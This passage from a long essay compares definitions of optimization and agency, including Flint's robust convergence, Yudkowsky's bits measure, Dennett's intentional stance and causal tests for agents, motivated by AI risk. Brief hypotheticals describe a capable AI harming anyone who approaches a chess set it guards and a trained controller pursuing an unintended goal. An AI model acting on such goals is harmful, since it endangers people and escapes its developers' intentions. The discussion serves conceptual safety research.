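Twenty coins on a table show the difference. Suppose they all land heads by luck. If more heads is better and each coin is fair, the result scores 20 bits. But if someone turns one coin over, it stays tails, so the coins are not an optimizing system. Now suppose a person stands at the table and turns every coin to heads. The result and score are the same, but if someone else turns a coin over, the person will turn it back. Yudkowsky can also tell the two cases apart by asking whether assuming a goal makes the events easier to describe, but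 he needs more evidence than the one result.

The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because Flint's sets can supply a baseline for Yudkowsky's formula. Suppose a random configuration from a system's basin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of already being in the target set. With that random draw as the baseline, reaching the target set scores 10 bits, provided the target configurations all rank equally with each other and above the rest. For the bottle cap, the basin and the target set are the same, so the chance is 1 and the score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The cap scored 10 bits in the earlier example because the baseline was a bottle without a cap. Much of the disagreement about the cap is therefore about which baseline to use.

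Disturbance also appears in *Measuring Optimization Power*, but only as part of Yudkowsky's condition about what an observer can predict. For Flint, recovery from disturbance is a physical property of the system that doesn't depend on the observer, so reading a program's source code doesn't change whether it counts as an optimizing system. Flint's definition only partly meets Filan's hope of recognizing an optimizer without running it. A little algebra gives the basin of the square-root program, but nobody can work out the basin of a large trained controller that way, and testing disturbances one at a time means letting it act.

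## What robust convergence lets in and leaves out

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water has no larger basin of states from which it moves into the bottle. Readers of the essay soon found simple objects that do have such a basin. One suggested a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other. Heat flows along the bar until the temperature is even, whatever the starting pattern, as long as the metal doesn't vaporize. If someone holds a flame to the middle, that heat spreads out too. The bar therefore moves from a large set of temperature patterns into a tiny set of even ones, and it recovers from disturbance.

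The reader noted that a bottle cap keeps its shape in much the same way. A plastic cap springs back after a gentle squeeze. So the cap is an optimizing system with respect to its shape, because many slightly bent shapes lead back to the original, but it isn't one with respect to the position of the water.

The reader was thinking of AI. Training might bring the average size of a network's parameters to roughly the same value wherever they start. The definition would then count this as optimization, and would do the same for any other quantity that settles down. The reader liked the definition but wanted a way to pick out the worrying cases. Robustness doesn't provide one, because a metal bar still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, while an AI could stop working if its computer lost a tiny piece.

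The AI researcher Ramana Kumar suggested a larger example, in which a big black hole is added to a galaxy. If the black hole gradually swallows the stars, the galaxy seems to be optimizing for a very big black hole. Flint agreed that this would qualify, as would a large planet that eventually absorbs its smaller neighbours. In a real galaxy most stars would go on orbiting, like Flint's satellite, but the example works for any system in which the matter does fall in.

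Flint gave a similar answer about water. A reader had pictured an upturned bottle cap holding a little water, which will evaporate from almost any starting arrangement and leave the cap dry. Flint explained that Filan's cap was on a bottle, but accepted that a container built to evaporate water wherever it lands and condense it in the centre would be an optimizing system. Flint compared both the container and the black hole to a ball rolling downhill, which also has no agency.

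These answers are consistent, since Flint already counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. But Kosoy's review of the essay points out that studying "optimization risks" would then mean including pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. Both need very different solutions from AI risks. Kosoy thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball rolls to the bottom of whatever valley it is in.

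Kosoy also argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, which is right for a single disturbance. But if someone resets the square-root program's guess to 1 after every third step, the program never finishes, even though each reset leaves the guess inside the basin. A condition about repeated disturbances would therefore add something to the definition, but Flint doesn't specify how often a system has to recover.

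### What to include in a configuration

A program that only sets a variable to zero, repeatedly, also meets Flint's conditions. It recovers from disturbance better than the square-root program because no starting number makes it diverge. If the variable takes up 32 bits of memory and every starting value is equally likely, reaching zero scores 32 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. With a 64-bit variable, the same program scores 64 bits.

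The reader who raised this case showed that the same trick works on any system. Suppose half of a system's configurations are in its target set, so reaching the set scores 1 bit. If someone adds 100 spare binary digits to the description and a rule that resets them all to zero at every step, the score rises to 101 bits, even though the system does nothing new.

The reader suggested requiring the simplest adequate description, but doubted that this would make observers agree. With Kolmogorov complexity, changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. The reader wanted a similar guarantee for optimizing systems but thought it might be impossible. Flint insists on describing a complete physical system, which rules out digits that exist only on paper but not the program that sets a variable to zero, because the program's memory is physical.

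The level of detail matters too. An even temperature is a tiny target for the metal bar if one counts temperature patterns. But nearly all the exact positions and motions of the atoms that are possible at a given energy produce an almost even temperature, so counting those makes the target set fill nearly the whole basin. Flint excludes the universe from optimizing systems for this reason. The reader who suggested the bar made the same point, noting that the universe looks like an extremely powerful optimizer if one counts only large-scale states, though it takes almost forever to reach its target.

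Another reader argued that counting arrangements of atoms leaves no optimizing systems among closed physical systems. If someone seals up soil, air and fungal spores, a mushroom may grow, but the total entropy rises, so there are far more ways to arrange the atoms into the final state than into the original one. Like Yudkowsky, *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* connects optimization with a reduction in entropy, and it adds that the reversibility of physical laws prevents such a reduction in an isolated system as a whole.

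Suppose a ball can start from eight places in a valley. It always ends up at the bottom, but it warms the ground and stirs the air a little differently each time. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the valley as a whole ends up in eight different states. The eight starting points lead to one result only if we count the ball's position and ignore the changes in the ground and air.

Flint doesn't think it's a serious problem that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays, because people also say that a thermostat keeps a house at the right temperature without adding that both will someday fall apart. This is reasonable, but the mushroom objection applies even while the mushroom is growing. Answering it requires either letting the waste heat leave the system or not counting it.

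In comments posted by a colleague, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found that other classifications also depend on how the system is described. Flint excludes a satellite because it doesn't return to its orbit after a push. But thin air gradually slows a satellite in low orbit until it ends up as burned debris on the Earth's surface. If that end state is the target, the satellite is like a ball in a valley. If the satellite carries a rocket that corrects its course, the orbit becomes the target and the drag becomes a disturbance.

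Flint's billiard table has the same problem. Its balls always come to rest. If a configuration includes the balls' speeds, the configurations in which nothing moves form a small target set, and the table is an optimizing system for stillness. Flint says instead that the table recovers along no dimension, because moving a ball changes where the balls come to rest.

The same researcher imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, although the second law prevents a real cap from doing this without a source of energy. Flint had said that the basin for a capped bottle is the set of configurations with the water inside. If the one-way cap has the same basin, the definition excludes it even though the water moves into the bottle.

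It would be better to define the basin as mathematicians do, as every configuration that leads to the target set. Nobody then has to choose a basin, and the one-way cap qualifies while the ordinary cap doesn't. But people still have to choose which configurations to count and which target to use, and even the ordinary cap qualifies if the target is the cap's shape.

### A solver that works by formula

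Flint's definition also excludes programs that almost everyone would say perform optimization. Consider the function 2x² + xy + 1.5y² − 9x − 5y, which has a single lowest point. The slope there is zero in both directions, which gives two equations:

4x + y = 9
x + 3y = 5

A program can solve these by elimination. Subtracting a quarter of the first equation from the second leaves 2.75y = 2.75, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 2. If someone changes the 2.75 on the right to 5.5 during the calculation, no later step will correct the mistake, and the program will output y = 2 and x = 1.75.

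Another program could start with a guess for y, use the first equation to find x, use the second to find a new y, and repeat. Starting from 0, y becomes 0.917, then 0.993, then 0.999. If someone then overwrites y with 100, it becomes 9.25, then 1.69, 1.06 and 1.005, because each round removes eleven twelfths of the error. Both programs find the lowest point of the same function, but only this one is an optimizing system.

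A reader asked Flint whether there was any reason not to call the first kind of program an optimizer. Flint answered that methods without repeated steps are rare in practice. For example, the formula for solving a quadratic equation requires a square root, which computers usually find by successive approximation. Flint also said that elimination is so unstable that people mostly solve linear equations with the singular value decomposition, an iterative method that breaks a table of numbers into simpler ones. Flint said this method reduces an error introduced midway to zero.

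This overstates the case. Elimination, with the equations reordered to limit rounding errors, is the usual way to solve ordinary sets of linear equations. The standard programs for the singular value decomposition overwrite the matrix as they go, so if someone changes an entry midway, they converge on the answer for a different matrix. So even an iterative method may not recover from a disturbance.

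Flint conceded the main point, that the definition doesn't match the ordinary use of "optimization". Flint is interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances, and considers them central to AI and agency. To Flint, "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them, but it seemed close enough.

The reader was not satisfied, because time isn't part of the problem "find the x with the highest score", and it would be surprising if a solution had to involve it. A program could test a thousand options simultaneously and output the best without improving a guess. Someone else proposed using "maximizer" for anything that finds the highest value and keeping "optimizer" for things that improve step by step.

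Another participant tried to show that the formula-based solver meets Flint's definition. Before the program runs, the memory reserved for the answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains the solution, so the program moves from a large set of configurations to a small one. If it runs in a loop, it will also restore the answer after a change. But the same is true of a program that repeatedly writes the stored number 1.41421 into memory. The participant more or less accepted that every program with an output would count. The original reader replied that the solver is an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition should explain that sense.

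For an AI system that acts in the world, it may not matter much whether its calculations recover from disturbances. A robot could use a formula to recalculate its whole route every second from wherever it is. If someone carries it down the street, it will calculate a new route from there and still reach its destination. The robot and its surroundings are then an optimizing system, although the calculation on its own isn't.

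### Goals without a smaller target

One of Flint's readers imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular arrangement for as long as possible. Once someone disturbs the pieces, it no longer cares about them. The basin and the target set both consist of the configurations with the pieces in place, so the definition excludes this AI for the same reason it excludes the bottle cap, even though the AI might do terrible things to anyone who approached the board.

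Including possible intruders in the configuration lets the definition count the AI as an optimizer. The basin then contains situations in which someone is about to knock over the pieces, and the target set contains only those in which the pieces are in place and nobody threatens them. The AI moves its surroundings from the threatened situations into the target set. An ordinary bottle cap does nothing about an approaching pair of pliers, so it still doesn't count as an optimizer. This approach is better than asking what would have happened to the chess set without the AI, because that counterfactual-difference test would also count the cap.

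Flint's definition also has trouble with someone who always wants to travel faster, because they will try to exceed any speed they reach, so no set of states counts as having arrived. The reader who suggested this case would replace the target set with a utility function and look for systems that keep increasing it. Another argument for this change is that Flint never defines moving "towards" a target set. If a system doesn't have to reach the set, we need some way to tell whether it is getting closer. But if a utility function ranks all configurations, it isn't clear why separating targets from the rest is still useful.

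Flint admitted that the definition can't handle systems that move in a consistent direction without a final target, but worried that if any ranking of states were allowed, every system would count as moving up some ranking. Flint found it "quite dicey" to require that the ranking have a short description, and wanted the definition to pick out systems that return to their course when people disturb them.

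The reader doubted that every system would qualify and gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens. Only a ranking that treats all configurations as equal would fit this system, and Flint agreed that this should count as zero optimization. The exchange made Flint more optimistic about using a ranking, if someone could find a measure of how tightly a system narrows its future.

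The reader also saw a deeper problem with disturbances. Switching off an advanced AI takes only a tiny physical change, but it turns a powerful optimizer into a system that does nothing. To count this as a large disturbance in the relevant sense, one must already know which part of the system is doing the optimizing. The reader therefore preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, perhaps as planning towards a goal, even if the definition was vague at first.

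### Earlier versions of the definition

Flint's idea reminded one reader of attempts in the 1950s to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal. The researchers were influenced by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Such attempts had begun by 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow analysed purpose in terms of observable behaviour in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They were particularly interested in negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a goal to correct its course.

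Their examples anticipate several in the later debate. A gun serves its user's purpose but has no goal of its own, much as Filan says of the bottle cap and its designer. A torpedo that homes in on its target does have a goal. They also called a snake's strike at a frog purposeful, but they classed it separately from behaviour guided by feedback because the strike is too fast for the snake to adjust on the way. Flint could treat the formula-based solver in the same way.

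Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) made the idea more exact by requiring an animal's responses to match each of a range of possible circumstances, so that it would reach the goal in all of them. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in 1977. For Nagel, a goal-directed system is plastic, meaning it can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and persistent, meaning it compensates for disturbances. These properties closely resemble Flint's conditions about the basin and disturbance.

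They also include a ball in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from any side and after any moderate push. In a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that thinkers before Newton accepted similar cases, regarding both falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because each was heading for its natural place. Nagel took this as a reason to doubt that the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis, but he still favoured defining goal-directedness by how a system is organized.

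In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, Nagel (1977) excluded the ball by requiring that the variables controlling the result be independent of one another. At any given moment, and within certain limits, each variable must be able to take any value whatever the values of the others. One of Nagel's examples is the amount of water in the blood. If there is too much, the kidneys remove more, and if there is too little, water enters the blood from tissues such as muscle. No law of physics makes the kidneys work harder whenever the blood contains too much water, and in a patient with damaged kidneys they don't. The connection exists only because of how a healthy body is organized.

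In a shallow bowl, by contrast, the force that pulls the ball back is nearly proportional to its distance from the centre. The force at 2 centimetres is about twice the force at 1 centimetre. Distance and force are therefore not independent, so the ball isn't goal-directed under Nagel's condition. The condition excludes the metal bar and the black hole for the same reason, since differences in temperature determine the flow of heat, and mass and distance determine the pull of gravity.

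The bottle cap fails as well. When water presses against the cap, the cap presses back exactly as hard, so the two forces are not independent. The cap's tightness is independent of where the water is, but the cap doesn't tighten itself when water leaks out, so it doesn't compensate for the disturbance. The superintelligent cap from the discussion of Filan's essay would pass, because it could grip harder when someone pulled and nothing in physics would force it to.

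This seems to give the right answers only if the variables are chosen well. Someone can throw a ball from any point in the bowl at any speed, so its position and velocity are independent in Nagel's sense. Gravity also changes a displaced ball's velocity in the direction that brings it back. The ball therefore appears to qualify when it is described by its position and velocity. Nagel could reply that the force, not the velocity, controls the ball's return, but then the definition needs a rule for identifying the controlling variables.

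Flint's square-root program has a similar ambiguity. Mathematically, the guess determines the slope, just as the ball's position determines the force. In a computer, the two numbers can be stored in separate memory cells, and someone with a debugger can set each to any value. The program therefore meets Nagel's condition only when it is treated as hardware rather than as mathematics.

Philosophers still disagree about which systems count as goal-directed. In *Teleology*, Tugby regards houseplants and thermostats as arguably goal-directed, and suggests that the water and rock cycles might well be too.

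### Blocks, gliders and eaters

Kumar later wrote *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* with Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika. It tests Flint's ideas in Conway's Game of Life, a world whose rules are fully specified. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

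Vika and Kumar match several of Flint's examples to patterns in this world:

| Flint's example | Pattern | What the pattern does | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Stays the same | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | Travels across the grid, repeating its shape | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys certain gliders that hit it, then regains its shape | Yes |

The block is a square of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so nothing changes. If someone deletes one cell, the empty corner still has three live neighbours and comes back to life at the next step. But if someone adds a live cell beside one edge, the two nearest cells have four live neighbours each and die, and the whole pattern disappears within four steps.

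The block, which stands in for the bottle cap, repairs one kind of damage, just as a real cap springs back after a gentle squeeze. It doesn't count as an optimizing system because it can't survive the collisions that an eater survives. In the discussion of their essay, Vika and Kumar said that the block would qualify if it were robust to being hit by a glider.

An empty board is an even more awkward case. If someone adds a lone live cell, it dies at the next step and the board is empty again. Vika and Kumar realized that if this makes the empty board an optimizing system, then so is every finite pattern, because each is unaffected by some added cells that soon die out. For example, a lone cell added far from a glider doesn't change the glider. The definition avoids this result only if the disturbances include some that could do real damage.

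Their framework makes this choice explicit by specifying a set of surroundings, C, that a pattern has to cope with and a property, P, that the game must have as it continues. Optimization comes in degrees, because C can include more or fewer surroundings and P can be more or less demanding. This is clearer than a general condition about disturbances, but what counts as optimization still depends on who chooses C and P. One reader wondered how to track an agent that leaves its original region or merges with its surroundings.

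### Replacing the target set with an ordering

Altair, who leads Dovetail, takes a different approach that is meant to include rolling balls. One of his examples is a cloudy planet where space probes keep turning up far from their landing sites and close to one another. Huge craters cover the planet, and the probes are rolling to the bottom. Altair calls a crater a very simple optimizing system, with lower positions ranking higher in the ordering.

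*Order-theoretic optimization*, another page from Dovetail's wiki, defines optimization using just two orderings, a ranking of a system's states and the sequence of moments in time. A system is optimizing if its state moves up the ranking as time passes. A ball rolling downhill meets this condition even though it has no feelings. Dovetail chose such a general definition partly because a theorem that assumes less about a system is more likely to apply to real systems.

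The two orderings show whether a system is optimizing but not how strongly. For that, Altair adds probabilities. If p(before) and p(after) are the baseline probabilities of doing at least as well as the earlier state and the later one, the change in bits is:

log₂ (p(before) / p(after))

If a system with eight equally likely states moves from the sixth-best to the second-best, the probability of a state at least as good falls from 6/8 to 2/8. The move therefore counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of optimization. The reverse move counts as −1.58 bits, and staying put counts as zero.

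Replacing the target set with an ordering changes several of the disputed verdicts:

| Case | Flint's definition | Moving up an ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | Yes, if lower is better |
| Cap on a full bottle | No | No, because the water stays where it is |
| Formula-based solver, run once | No | Yes, if the correct answer ranks highest |
| AI guarding a chess set, counting only the pieces | No | No, because the pieces stay where they are |
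| Traveller who keeps speeding up | No | Yes, if faster is better |
| Coins that land heads one after another by luck | No | Yes, if more heads is better |

The ordering handles the traveller and the solver well, but it doesn't help with the AI that guards the chess set. The lucky coins are a new false positive, because the definition doesn't require that they would have landed heads on another occasion, or that a coin would return to heads if someone turned it over. Dovetail treats robustness as an additional measure that applies when the optimization comes from a particular part of the system.

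Flint's worry about rankings also applies here. Altair admits in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that anyone can wait to see which state a system ends up in and then choose an ordering that ranks that state highest. As with the rigged coin, Altair answers that such an ordering deserves very little credence unless it has a short description.

Altair expects real optimizers to have orderings that are easy to describe. If a system represents what it is optimizing for, that representation has to fit inside part of the system, so it must be much smaller than a full description of the system's state. This is a good reason to expect short descriptions from an AI with an explicit goal. But a short description doesn't rule out a simple physical process, since "the temperature is even" and "the variable is zero" are also very short. The spare digits that always return to zero remain a problem too,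 because a few words describe them however many bits they add to the score.

Altair suggests two further checks for a system in which one region controls the optimization. An observer can test whether it still pursues the same goal in other environments, or look inside for a stored criterion and for sensors that guide its actions. Flint's definition relies on something like the first check, and the definition by Hubinger and colleagues relies on something like the second. Finding dangerous optimizers therefore still depends largely on the approaches that the ordering was meant to generalize.

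Dovetail doesn't present the ordering as a finished answer. *Defining optimization* says that an optimizing system currently has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". It lists finding a definition among the group's core research problems. In *About this wiki*, Altair writes that researchers in the theory of agents would agree on very few statements about their field without changing them, and he asks readers to treat the wiki's claims about optimization as Dovetail's opinion.

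## Whether being an optimizer depends on who describes the system

Flint's target set and Altair's ordering both depend on how the system is described. A metal bar is an optimizing system if the description uses temperatures, but not if it lists the position and motion of every atom. Some philosophers and AI researchers accept this dependence because they think calling something an optimizer means that it can be described well in terms of goals. Most of them write about "agents" or "goal-directed" systems, and few would include a ball rolling downhill. But they are still asking whether a system acts for the sake of an objective or merely brings it about.

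### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. The *design stance* relies on the thing working as designed, so almost anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock contains a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict what it will do, and the prediction requires the physical stance.

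Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett applies this to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. The strategy even works for lightning. An electrician explaining to Dennett how to protect a water pump said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

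Dennett argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and "voluminously", the system has beliefs in the fullest sense. His closest example to a bottle cap is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. The description is accurate but useless, because everyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put. The same is true of describing a bottle cap as "wanting" to keep water in. Dennett also lists kidneys and hearts among the things whose behaviour people can predict from the design stance. Filan's preferred description of the liver, as an organ that removes toxins and makes proteins, is also a design-stance description.

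Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. But he thinks it is an objective fact whether a strategy succeeds. He tests this in *The intentional stance* with imaginary physicists who can predict the closing value of the Dow Jones index days in advance by tracking particles, without needing to treat any stockbroker as having beliefs. Dennett argues that they would still be missing a real pattern. A broker could place the same order with many different movements and words, and the market would react the same way each time.

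The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He says a goal is worth mentioning when it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find one mechanism common to all of them. A thermostat fails this condition because the same mechanism closes the switch every time, and a bottle cap fails it too.

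### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if the description is a goal that the system pursues. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the system's inputs and outputs.
2. List possible device rules, giving simpler ones more weight. Calculate how probable the recorded outputs are under each rule, and take the weighted average, D.
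3. List possible goals, again with weights. For each goal, work out the best actions, allow for some mistakes, and calculate how probable the recorded outputs are. The weighted average is A.
4. Start with even odds that the system is an agent, and apply Bayes' theorem.

The result is:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, and an agent's only possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it was almost certainly a device.

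Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat on the "knife edge", because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal-based description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that suggests AlphaGo's moves is a clearer case. It plays Go well even without the tree search, and a mechanical description of it would have to list a huge number of parameters, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The procedure therefore favours calling the network an agent, although the search-based definition would exclude it unless it searches internally.

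The paper doesn't apply its procedure to a bottle cap, but the result can be estimated. Suppose the cap could either hold or come loose at each moment, and always holds. The rule "hold, whatever happens" and the goal "keep the water in" both predict this perfectly, so only their simplicity can separate them. If the rule takes 5 bits to state and the goal takes 15, the rule has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight, so the probability that the cap is an agent is about 0.1 per cent.

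But an agent could also have the goal "hold", which might take only 6 bits, and including it raises the probability to about a third. If coming loose isn't a possible output, every sensible model predicts the cap's behaviour with certainty, so the probability stays at one half however long anyone watches. The procedure never gives a confident yes for the cap, and it gives a confident no only if the observer leaves out trivial goals.

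Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. In one of their experiments, a triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. An observer who considered only agents with a fixed goal would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly a device, while one who allowed for agents that occasionally change goals would conclude that it was almost certainly an agent.

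In the most general version, the devices include every possible computer program, among them programs that take a goal and work out the best actions. Any agent can then be described as a device with a fixed number of extra bits. If the planning part takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to one. The researchers suggest giving less weight to slow programs, but the calculation doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They would compensate by penalizing complicated goals more heavily. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them.

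### Four choices of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no refinement could remove such choices. They start from a common account of agency with four conditions, and claim that checking each condition requires first making a choice. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
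| The system has a boundary | What is inside it | A stick could be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to consider | When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's fall seems to originate outside the wall |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees fits the goal of setting 20 degrees |
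| It adapts its actions to the goal | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input |

The premise about the boundary is the weakest, because drawing the boundary differently may just pick out a different system. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their conclusion doesn't depend on that premise alone. The premise about goals is the strongest, because every system that produces outputs behaves as if it had some goal, and an objective that scores everything as zero fits any behaviour. The brick and the orderings that people choose afterwards present the same problem.

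Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent must meet all four conditions in the same frame, and a bottle cap might fail at least one of them in every sensible frame. For example, it might have a goal only in frames where it doesn't adapt. The cap would then not be an agent in any sensible frame, even though whether it meets each condition depends on the choice of frame. To show that agency itself depends on the frame, one needs a system, plausibly a thermostat, that meets all four conditions in one sensible frame but not in another.

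Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. They offer no formal proof and leave open how to select a frame, but they mention that one could prefer frames that help to predict or explain behaviour. This would exclude the goal they jokingly give a rock, to convince all observers that it is a rock, because assigning that goal doesn't help to predict anything new. Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions would also exclude it.

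Why someone is asking can rule out more frames. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a controller will pursue an unintended outcome after deployment. They have reason to draw the boundary around the part that will be deployed, and to consider outcomes that would matter to people. This doesn't settle every case, but it leaves much less room for disagreement than the word "arbitrary" suggests.

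### Agency as a mechanical fact

Filan holds the opposite view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. The objection that reading a program's source code can't stop it from being an optimizer also applies to the intentional stance. A controller has the same effects whether or not anyone has read its code.

Dennett could reply that someone who has the code can still see the pattern, even if they don't need it. The objection also applies only in part to the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, because that calculation depends on how long the mechanical rule is, not on whether someone can run it. A large network's parameters make the rule long even for someone who has the file. But the calculation may give the wrong answer for an optimizer with very short code. Orseau and colleagues also allow the weights to reflect what the observer already knows. An engineer who has read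 the code would give almost all the weight to that exact rule, so Filan's objection would apply again.

A stronger argument for the mechanical view is that something inside the agent trained on mazes with red doors determines whether it will pursue doors or red things in new situations. This was true before anyone found a good description of the agent. The fact that a goal fits past behaviour is not by itself a reason to expect it to fit behaviour in situations nobody has observed. Arguments about AI risk depend on how systems behave in those situations, so they need some account of what produces the behaviour.

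Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025) that behaviour alone can't establish agency. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, so a result can hide superior ability. Systems that behave alike can also work very differently inside. They say that if researchers infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the definition of agency, and a good imitation of an agent counts as an agent.

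The poker example shows that one result isn't enough to identify the better player, but the results of hundreds of games would be, and those are behaviour too. The point about different mechanisms is a more convincing reason to look inside a system, though it doesn't determine what to look for.

Kagan and colleagues propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems remember past inputs but combine them by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule, and only these systems can be agents. This condition excludes a bottle cap, and Kagan and colleagues exclude thermostats too.

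They object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. However, their own classes also seem to depend on how one describes the system. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their formula for Class I requires that one can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but nobody can work out a room's temperature from knowing that the heating is on.

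The line between Classes II and III has a similar problem. A computer that trains a network runs a fixed program, and the network's parameters are numbers in its memory. If the parameters count as part of the rule, the rule changes and the computer is in Class III. If they count as memory, the rule is fixed and the computer is in Class II. The condition could also miss the system that worries Filan. A controller whose parameters no longer change after training might plan very effectively towards the wrong result but be in Class II, and so not count as an agent.

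### Changing what actions do

A middle course is to fix a description of the system first and then test by experiment whether it is an optimizer. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

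Their simplest experiment involves a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left becomes better if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or if the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way. If the mouse learns about either change, perhaps over many trials, and switches sides, it is behaving like an agent. The experimenter can then make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

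This test counts the Go player as an optimizer, because the player would choose different moves after learning that the rules had changed, whether or not Shin was standing behind them. It excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. It excludes the bottle cap for the same reason, since a cap wouldn't grow to fit a wider bottle.

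Kenton and colleagues add that the answer depends on whether one counts the process that created a system as part of it. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

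By the same reasoning, the cap together with its designer is an agent, since the designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. The rock in the pipe has no such designer, unless someone chose it for the job. The test explains why a cap looks more purposeful than a rock even though neither adapts, and it is consistent with Filan's view that the purpose comes from the designer.

This is less helpful for trained controllers. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has stopped, while the policy and its training process together are. They think the relevant notion of agency often has to include the creation process. But in a different world, training would have produced a different lookup table just as surely as a different planner, so including it doesn't help Filan determine whether the controller contains a lookup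 table or a planner. Without the training process, the controller passes only if it can learn about a change and respond to it.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse values. Kenton and colleagues limit this choice somewhat by requiring that someone be able to measure each variable and change it independently. Once the variables are fixed, the result depends on how the system responds, not on the observer's opinion.

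*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out another choice. Someone can write the same causal model with or without labels that separate ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is, from the rules that govern them, such as how often the cheese is on the right. The method finds an agent only in the labelled version.

### A score instead of a verdict

MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They consider every level of competence at the goal and use the one that predicts best, so that imperfect agents also count. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and a mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, the mouse scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses. A mouse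 that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

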